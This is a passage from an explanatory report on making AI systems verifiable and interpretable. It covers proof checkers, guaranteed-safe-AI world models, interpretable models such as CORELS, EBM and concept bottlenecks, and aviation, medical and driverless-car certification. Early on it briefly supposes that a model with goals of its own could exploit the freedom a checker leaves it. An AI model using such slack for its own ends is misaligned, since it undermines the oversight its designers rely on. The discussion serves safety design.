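Partial checkers can still be useful. Russell mentions two lawyers and their firm who were fined for giving a court fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT. A program that looked up each case in a legal database would have caught this, but it would not have detected a false description of what the judges decided in a real case.

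Where no simple checker exists, developers might use another large learned model as the checker. But it may make the same mistakes as the proposer, just as separately written versions of a program often contain the same mistakes.

A checker also leaves the model free to choose any output that passes. For example, a rota can satisfy every rule and still give one nurse all the weekends. If designers worry that the model has goals of its own, they should leave it as few choices as possible, for instance by requiring one particular answer rather than any acceptable one.

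Russell's proposed chips would extend this design to every program by refusing to run software without a proof. He suggests that the hardware could at first just check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. A signature shows who released a program but not what the program will do. The stronger version, proof-carrying code, needs a specification that covers the harm in question, and for many harms nobody has one.

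### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, extends the idea from programs to their effects on the world. Russell and Yoshua Bengio are among its authors. Their approach combines three things. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can instead prove that the probability of breaking the specification is below a stated limit:

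Pr(specification broken, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Suppose an AI system controls the water level in a tank. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 cm. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute while the outlet valve is shut. The valve takes two minutes to open and then lets water out faster than it can come in. The depth sensor takes a reading once a minute and is accurate to within 1 cm.

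The engineer adds a rule that overrides the AI system and opens the valve whenever the sensor reads 90 cm or more. In the worst case, the reading is just under 90 cm when the true depth is just under 91 cm. By the next reading the water is just under 94 cm deep, so the valve starts to open, and two minutes later the depth is still just under 100 cm. The verifier can prove that the water stays below 100 cm without examining the AI system, as long as that system can't interfere with the rule.

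Now suppose melting snow makes the water rise by 4 cm a minute. By the same calculation, it could reach 91 + 4 + 8 = 103 cm. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on a wrong world model. The If Anyone Builds It website makes the same objection to proofs about superintelligent systems.

Engineers usually respond by choosing a cautious model. If the engineer assumes that the water could rise by 5 cm a minute, the valve must open at a reading of 84 cm, because 84 + 1 + 5 + 10 = 100. The guarantee then still holds during the snowmelt, though the tank usually holds less water. The engineer can also monitor the inflow and, if it exceeds the assumed maximum, switch to a safe mode, such as shutting off the supply. Aircraft designers use monitors in a similar way. Monitoring works if the failure can be detected early enough and a safe mode exists.

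Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that most of the dangers people worry about are far more complicated than water in a tank. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require accurate measurements of the starting conditions and a model of the human body far more accurate than any that exists. Nobody can produce comparable measurements or models to predict how a chatbot's advice will affect its millions of users.

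Supporters can sometimes restrict an action instead of predicting its harm. A DNA-printing machine could reject any sequence that isn't on an approved list, and a program can check the list without modelling the body. But the machine would also reject useful new sequences until somebody approved them. The approach also doesn't help when a harmful action looks the same as a harmless one, as is often true of advice.

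Building the world model is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help write it. Some critics think this would only replace one problem with another, because people would have to check a very long model written by a black box. Checking it should still be easier than checking a neural network, since the model would consist of statements with defined meanings that experts could review separately and compare with measurements. But the experts might not notice that the model leaves something out, like the false signal from the lander's legs.

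Dalrymple has led a £59 million research programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. Engineers already had world models, specifications and proofs for some narrow control systems. Nobody seems to have published a working combination of all three for what a general-purpose AI system does in the world. It isn't clear that anyone could write the specification for the broadest uses.

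Even a guarantee that depends on a doubtful assumption can make a system easier to manage, because the assumption is written down. The tank's operators know they have to watch the inflow. If a black box controlled the valve with no rule to override it, they might find out which conditions it couldn't handle only when the tank overflowed.

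## How much performance do understandable designs give up?

Models that people can understand often do about as well as black boxes on data in tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. They are usually slightly less accurate on images. On language, they have been either much less accurate or only partly understandable.

Researchers differ on how much performance interpretable models give up. Barbiero and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these models now perform comparably to powerful black boxes. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues wrote that people still often have to choose between an interpretable model with limited performance and a black box. Both claims can be right, depending on the task.

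### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, people should replace black boxes with models that are interpretable by design. People can understand how these models work without a separate explanation method. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, which nobody would then need.

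Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate the scores, found that it relied on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores without working the way COMPAS does.

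She also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When data are structured and each column means something, she says, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. Understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by examining the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

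### Four lines against COMPAS

A program called CORELS produced this list of rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

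CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the list predicts an arrest. If she were 24 with the same record, it would predict no arrest. The list also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could find these oddities in a minute and object to them in court.

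According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a list that uses only age, sex and prior offences.

However, COMPAS is not hard to match. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it was right about 65% of the time on the Florida records, and that a formula using only age and prior convictions did slightly better. Experts designed COMPAS, which isn't a neural network, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it provides little evidence about whether a short list can match a large learned model.

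### Credit data and additive models

The FICO challenge was a better test because entrants could use any method. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. It asked researchers to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years and to explain their predictions.

Rudin's team found less than one percentage point of difference in accuracy between deep neural networks and simple statistical methods. That is within the range of chance. If testers set aside 2,000 records and a model gets three-quarters of them right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

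√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point. The team therefore submitted a model that people could read, and FICO gave it a special award. It was component-based in a modest way, with a small model for each aspect of an applicant's finances and a final step that combined their scores. IBM researchers won first prize, also with an interpretable model.

An additive model extends the scorecards that lenders already use. It calculates

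score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f* is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, changes the score, and *b* is a constant. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns the curves from data and can add terms for pairs of inputs. The main alternatives are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each tree can use several inputs, so the overall effect of any one input is hard to see.

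*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared EBM with two leading boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Method | Average AUC on 24 real datasets | Average rank on all 40 datasets (lower is better) |
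|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.9094 | 2.80 |
| EBM (additive) | 0.9080 | 2.75 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.9079 | 3.20 |

On the real datasets, LightGBM correctly ordered 14 more pairs in every 10,000 than EBM did. (The other 16 datasets were artificial.) In credit scoring, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also cites results in which EBM performed comparably to XGBoost.

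Additive models don't always perform as well, however. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a more flexible type, in which the curve for one input can depend on the values of others. It matched or beat XGBoost on 6 of 10 tasks that involved choosing a category, but did worse on 11 of 14 that involved predicting a number. An additive model with dozens of curves is also hard to take in. The 2026 comparison included two models that were more compact, and they scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points (hundredths of the scale) below the leading methods.

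### Concepts before answers

Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data in which each column has a meaning. A single pixel has hardly any meaning, so even a short rule about pixels would explain almost nothing.

A concept bottleneck model gets round this by predicting named concepts first and using only those to choose its answer:

image *x* → concepts *c* → answer *y*

To identify a bird, one part of the model estimates concepts, such as whether the bird has a hooked beak or a red breast. The other part calculates the species from these estimates, often with a weighted sum. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the species, and penalises mistakes about either. If the model mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a person can correct that concept and see whether the predicted species changes.

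Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this version of the design in 2020 and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network identified about 82% correctly. The bottleneck model got about 80% when the researchers trained both parts together and 76% when they trained them separately. It did about as well as an ordinary network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

Training the parts together improves performance partly because the first part can pass on information that the concept names don't cover. A score labelled "hooked beak" might also contain some information about the background, so the better-performing model may be less interpretable than it looks.

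The model is a small example of component-based design, since people choose what passes between the parts. The first part is still a black box, though. People can see that it classified the beak as hooked, but not how.

### Concept bottlenecks for language

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of methods for understanding language models, says that interpretable designs typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in performance in tiny models that write children's stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

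A model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely tokens. If the ordinary model had a perplexity of 5, the concept-only model's would be over 50. A large gap is expected because concepts such as "animals" and "bedtime" describe what a story is about but don't determine whether the next word is "a" or "the".

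The loss mostly disappeared when the researchers added a residual, an extra channel for whatever the concepts leave out. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". But when they switched off the residual in their best model, its perplexity rose back to roughly that of the concepts-only model, so much of its fluency came from the part that people can't read. The concepts were still useful for control, because changing a concept had the same effect on the output whether the residual was on or off.

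The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model of this type, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the model chooses a token, its activations become the sum of three parts, so the score for each possible token is also a sum:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

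An automatic system labelled the training text with about 33,000 named concepts, and the model learned roughly 100,000 others during training. By the company's measure, concepts account for about 88% of the total contribution to the scores, but this figure includes the concepts that nobody defined in advance.

Unlike most post-hoc explanations, this breakdown is exact, but it covers only the last step. An ordinary opaque network still determines which concepts are active. If Steerling-8B misread the fortnightly payslip, the lender might see that a concept like "monthly salary" had contributed to the error, but not why the model activated it. Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B is "not a fully transparent model".

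In an independent study of Steerling-8B, Barbiero and colleagues found that, with the discovered concepts left out, its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its 33,000 named concepts. That is still too many for a person to follow, and restricting the model to 16 at a time made it perform worse.

Guide Labs published its own benchmark results in a summary on its website, also called *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6 on seven tests. Six ordinary models of similar size had averages ranging from 48.2 to 67.3 and took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. Guide Labs describes its model as within about 10% of the others on average, though it scored 23% below the best of them, OLMo 2.

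These figures don't measure the effect of interpretability alone, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts. They report that the models with concepts performed slightly worse, and that the gap did not grow with scale. If that holds for larger models, interpretable ones could perform almost as well as ordinary ones.

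That is a long way to extend the trend, because training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² calculations, less than 1% of the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

### Cutting most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers tried to make the whole network easier to read (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary network, nearly every weight is nonzero. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, which left about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models.

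The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining part is called a circuit. At equal overall loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

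The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which the model uses to close the text with the matching mark.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Russell wants developers to be able to foresee this kind of failure, although closing brackets is a very simple task.

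Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and use than ordinary models of comparable ability. They struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce the most advanced models, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Examining each circuit by hand took about a day. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights in such models have a recognisable function, which is not true of ordinary models.

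Kerce and Fox (2026) tried a milder restriction in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. They separated two kinds of information that an ordinary network mixes together, and limited how parts of the network's attention could share information. The strictest version increased the model's loss by 8%, and the version they recommend increased it by 2.5%.

| Design | Size | What people can read | Cost | Whose figures |
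|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts-only model | Tiny, with 2,000 tokens | The step from concepts to the next token | Over 10 times the perplexity | Barbiero and colleagues |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | The same step, apart from the residual | Small in smaller models; not isolated at full size | The developer, Guide Labs |
| Weight-sparse models | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100–1,000 times the computing power | The developer, OpenAI |
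| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million parameters | Which parts share information | 2.5–8% higher loss | The developers, Kerce and Fox |

So far, the designs that give up less performance have also made less of the model understandable. Nobody seems to have built a language model that people can understand in full and that performs as well as the models in everyday use.

### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building researchers' own knowledge of a problem into a system helps at first, but that more general methods usually overtake such systems later by using more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

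Machine translation followed a similar course. From the 1950s, programmers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began estimating probabilities from existing translations instead. To translate a French sentence *f*, their system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*)

The first component measured how natural the English was, and the second measured how well the French matched it. Both learned from data, but each had a stated function.

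In 2016 Google began replacing a later statistical translation system with a single neural network trained end to end. Google reported that this reduced errors by an average of 60% on simple sentences, according to human judges. Translation had therefore improved twice, first when learned components replaced hand-written rules and again when one large network replaced those components. Requiring the older design would have left people with worse translations.

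The lesson has limits, though. Sutton named learning and search as the two general methods that benefit from more computing power. Search is often a designed component, as in AlphaGo. Many leading systems still combine learned models with other software. AlphaProof sends its proofs to a checker, and coding agents run the programs they write to see whether they work. These additions improve performance, so developers use them without legal pressure.

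The bitter lesson is a strong argument against going back to hand-written knowledge, but a much weaker one against putting designed parts around a black box. However, those parts don't make the model inside easier to understand. More computing power might also help interpretable designs. Guide Labs used it to label over a trillion tokens, and Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and interpretability.

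### Small and large losses under a rule

A rule requiring interpretable models would place little burden on a lender that uses LightGBM. If it switched to EBM, it would probably hardly notice the difference in accuracy, and it would find it easier to give applicants reasons for a refusal.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would have to define "equally well", or a company could justify a black box with a lead of 0.0014 AUC. Companies would also have little reason to look for an interpretable model that might force their own product off the market. Her weaker alternative deals with this incentive problem better, because anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

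The first proposal would hardly affect large language models, because no interpretable model performs equally well. A stricter rule that required interpretable models regardless of performance would affect them a great deal. If an ordinary model cost $50 million to train, an equally capable weight-sparse one would cost at least $5 billion, assuming anyone could build it. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep their black-box models and comply another way, such as with a post-hoc explanation if the rule accepted one, or a permission check if the rule only concerned what the system does.

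## Which designs have aviation, medical and road-vehicle regulators approved?

Medical regulators have approved many products that contain trained networks, nearly always for narrow tasks. California lets Waymo carry paying passengers in driverless cars that rely on large trained networks. Aviation regulators have been stricter and don't seem to have approved a trained network for any function whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

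Companies in these fields often need approval before putting a product into use, as Russell wants for AI. Their products therefore give some idea of how such a rule affects design.

### A reason for every line of code

Aircraft makers usually get their software approved by following DO-178C, a 2011 guidance document that US and European regulators accept. It doesn't set a failure rate for software because, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can test for a rate as low as aviation needs. Instead, developers have to produce evidence of how they specified, wrote and checked the program. They need the most evidence at Level A, which covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and much less at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects.

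Suppose the software must warn the pilots if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer can write this as one line:

if height < 500 and wheels are up, sound the warning

The developer's records link the requirement to this line, the line to its tests, and the tests to their results. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that the links must work in both directions. An inspector can start from the requirement and find the code, or start from any line of code and find out why it is there. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), this ensures that the code meets every requirement and contains nothing extra.

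At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition makes a difference by itself. Three tests are enough for this line:

| Height | Wheels | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Yes |
| 600 feet | Up | No |
| 400 feet | Down | No |

The first two tests differ only in height, and the first and third differ only in the position of the wheels.

Suppose the developer trains a network to give the warning from camera images. The code that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies numbers, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. A few tests would run every line of this code but show almost nothing about when the warning sounds, because that depends on the network's weights. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight helps to meet.

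*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes how a developer could use a neural network under the existing guidance, but only at Level D, where its mistakes would do little harm. The method treats the trained model as part of the most detailed layer of requirements, which Level D developers don't have to trace.

DO-178C gives developers of critical software a strong reason to divide it into functions that they can specify and check separately. But software can meet its requirements and still cause an accident, as it did with the Mars Polar Lander. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the sensor readings were false, and MCAS responded to them much as its designers had intended.

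### ACAS Xu: from one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to choose one of five advisories: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers wrote a probability model of how aircraft move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated a score for each advisory in a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table.

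The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are too close in height. Each network has 300 units in six layers, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

An inspector can read any entry in the table, but the networks also give answers for the infinitely many situations between entries. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a program for proving properties of neural networks and tests it mainly on the ACAS Xu prototype.

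Reluplex takes advantage of the fact that each unit in these networks does one of two simple things. If its input is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. Consider a network with a single unit, where

*h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*y* = 3 − *h*

Suppose the developer wants to prove that *y* is at least 2 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The proof splits that range into two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, the unit outputs zero and *y* is 3. If *x* is above 0.5, then *y* = 4 − 2*x*, which is at least 2 because *x* is at most 1.

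A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a program can't check them one by one. Reluplex instead looks for an input that would break the rule. It lets some units temporarily have impossible values, corrects them as it goes, and divides the problem into cases only when it has to. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) says this made it possible to verify networks ten times larger than before.

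The researchers tested the networks against ten rules. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, which took about five hours. Proving that a network gives no alert for a sufficiently distant aircraft took about 50 hours. For another rule, Reluplex proved that 41 of the 45 networks complied and ran out of time on the other four. It also found inputs for which networks broke some rules, including one against changing the advisory unnecessarily when the aircraft were far apart in height.

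These guarantees are real but limited. The ten rules don't guarantee that the drone will never hit anything, and Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof. Each network has only about 13,000 weights. A model of the size Russell gave for ChatGPT has about 13 million times as many parameters, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

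The networks were for a prototype, and no regulator seems to have certified them. The standard for ACAS Xu published in 2020 uses tables. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the proofs only as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks. The lack of certification doesn't mean that a regulator examined and rejected the networks. Engineers already had a table that worked, so they had little reason to go through a difficult approval process just to save memory.

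### A backup that can take over

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without proving that it is safe. A simple monitor watches the controller and switches to a simple backup before the aircraft gets into a situation the backup couldn't recover from. The rule that opened the water tank's valve worked in much the same way.

Let *R* be the set of states from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe. The monitor allows the complex controller's next action only if every state that action could lead to is also in *R*. Otherwise the backup takes over. If the aircraft starts in *R*, it stays in *R* however badly the controller behaves, so engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the backup work.

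American F-16 fighters have had a system like this since 2014, except that the complex controller is the pilot. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a map of the ground. When the pilot is about to run out of room to pull up, the computer takes over. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, some of whom had passed out.

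The F-16 is a military aircraft, but in 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published a practice for using runtime assurance on other aircraft. Runtime assurance requires a component-based design, though the most capable component can remain a black box.

Runtime assurance is less useful for a network that locates a runway from camera images, because the monitor would need its own way to locate the runway. A monitor set cautiously may also take over unnecessarily, which could be dangerous during a landing.

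Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has worked on ways to approve the network itself. In a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean, it used a runway detector to develop what it calls learning assurance. As *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* describes it, developers check three things separately:

- the data, which they should be able to trace to its origins and which should cover the conditions in which the aircraft will operate;
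- the training, which should be repeatable and settle on a stable result;
- the trained model, which has to perform well enough and meet any guarantees needed in operation.

Developers would still have to trace requirements, but to data and test results instead of individual weights. This would make approval depend less on whether people can read the program and would suit a trained network much better than DO-178C does.

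EASA's first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, published in November 2025, mainly concerned systems that assist people or work alongside them. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. The agency planned to move gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. In these documents, neither regulator tells developers to replace trained networks with hand-written parts.

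### More than 1,600 authorisations in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been much more willing to approve trained models. Its list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had 1,451 entries a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

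The list doesn't show how many devices use deep learning. It gives details such as each device's name, manufacturer and specialist review panel, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* describes, but not the type of model. Many of the newer devices probably use deep learning, because deep networks are good at analysing images. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) found that image analysis was the most common use of AI among 1,016 authorisations.

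Most of these products didn't need the kind of trial that drugs go through. FDA Law Blog found that 96% of the 1,247 devices then on the list had come through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device may use different technology if it is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. A company might therefore get a neural network approved by comparing it with an older program. It would usually test the network on stored scans, which is much cheaper than following patients to see whether their health improves.

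The makers of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, had to provide stronger evidence because nothing like it was on sale. The program looks for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist checking the images. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, its makers tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It correctly identified about 87% of those who had the disease beyond a mild stage and about 90% of those who didn't. They had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

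IDx-DR also has a component-based design. Trained detectors look for particular signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and another program combines their results. This makes it easier for a doctor to see what the program is responding to, and may have reassured the FDA. But the FDA's requirements for later devices of this type cover clinical performance, software checks and user training, and don't include a separate detector for each sign.

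The FDA mainly restricts what a device may be used for. IntuitionLabs considers the clearance of Aidoc's CARE, a broad model for reading medical images, a landmark, but a clearance covers only the uses listed in it. A developer can therefore build a large, general model and get approval for one narrow use at a time.

Approval for open-ended uses looks much harder to get. According to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. The agency says on the list's page that it wants to identify language-model devices in a future update, and it encourages companies to mention the technology in their public summaries.

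### Approving future changes in advance

Companies often want to retrain a medical model as they collect more data. Until recently, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needed a new submission to the FDA, so companies usually kept their models fixed. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission.

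The plan has to describe each type of change, how the company will make and test it, and what risks it might create. For example, the maker of an eye-disease program might want to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could require the retrained program to still identify at least 87% of patients with the disease, in a test on images that the company hasn't used for training. If a new version gets 86%, the company can't release it. The company also can't use the plan to make the program detect a different disease.

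These plans make changes more predictable without requiring anyone to understand the model, but they depend on good test data. If the company tests 50 versions on the same images and releases the best, part of the apparent improvement may be luck.

Vehicle regulators have kept closer to the older approach. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), a summary of UN guidance, states that a software update must not significantly change a certified function unless the maker has it certified again. Regulated safety systems don't learn as the car drives. The maker retrains the model elsewhere, and the new version must be validated and assessed again, according to another document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

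### Waymo, Tesla and Wayve

Early driverless cars used a pipeline of separate programs for perception, predicting where other road users would go, and planning a path. In its early years, Waymo used many specialised models, including one that detected pedestrians and another that detected when a traffic light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has gradually replaced them with fewer, larger models.

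In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes a design with three large learned parts:

1. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) to locate objects around the car.
2. A slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for instance, it can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane is clear.
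3. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

The parts mostly pass each other long lists of numbers whose format they learned in training, but they also produce output that people can read, such as a list of nearby objects. Waymo trains all three parts together, so an error in the final path can lead to changes in every part. A Waymo researcher calls this end-to-end training, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In its stricter sense, the term means training a single network with no designed stages.

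A separate program in the car then checks the proposed path. This looks like runtime assurance, but Waymo hasn't published enough to show how simple or independent the program is. The third network also produces signals for checking paths, so the checks may depend partly on the networks whose errors they are meant to catch.

Separate parts make any pipeline easier to test. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-network design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo also chose its design for practical reasons, because it needed a part that reacts in milliseconds, and language models are slow and sometimes misjudge where objects are.

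Tesla has moved further from the older design and now uses an end-to-end network that takes camera images and controls the car. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer separate modules because they were much easier to debug, but found it very difficult to write human values as code. Wayve, a British company, has trained a single network for the whole driving task since it started in 2017.

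The difference may be smaller than the companies claim. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though the company has published little about how it works. Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down their use of modules because investors like the simpler story. Waymo also has an interest in the comparison. In August 2026 it told Axios that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet its safety standard, while recommending standards that would favour a company with its 15 years of testing.

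### Who may operate without a driver?

California requires a permit, so it is a good place to compare the companies. CBT News reported that Waymo was one of three companies allowed to operate driverless vehicles commercially in the state, and the only one with approval for a large robotaxi fleet. It had received seven approvals before it could charge passengers for driverless rides.

Tesla ran a limited robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, where the rules were less extensive. In the San Francisco area, it used human drivers with its driver-assistance software. Wayve doesn't seem to have had a commercial driverless permit in California either.

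Waymo, which has the largest approved fleet in California, uses identifiable parts, while the two best-known companies with end-to-end designs had no comparable approval there. This doesn't show that California rejected their designs, because companies can get a permit only if they apply and complete the earlier stages, and Waymo started many years before Wayve existed. Waymo also kept operating as it replaced its specialised models with a few large ones, so the state evidently didn't insist on the older design.

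California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) summarises them and mentions no preferred design. A company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also provide a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

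The required 50,000 test miles are far too few to measure injuries or deaths, since at the human injury rate they would produce about 0.04 reported injuries. Test permit holders together drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), so the requirement isn't much of an obstacle for a large company. The test miles can catch a car that often goes wrong, but the safety case has to provide most of the argument that the car is safe.

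Cruise, which also had a driverless permit in California, built its system from separate parts and still had a serious accident. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its collision-detection software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over when it should have stayed still, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

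Cruise identified the faulty function and changed it in a software recall, which might have been harder with an end-to-end network. But engineers found the fault only after someone was seriously hurt.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

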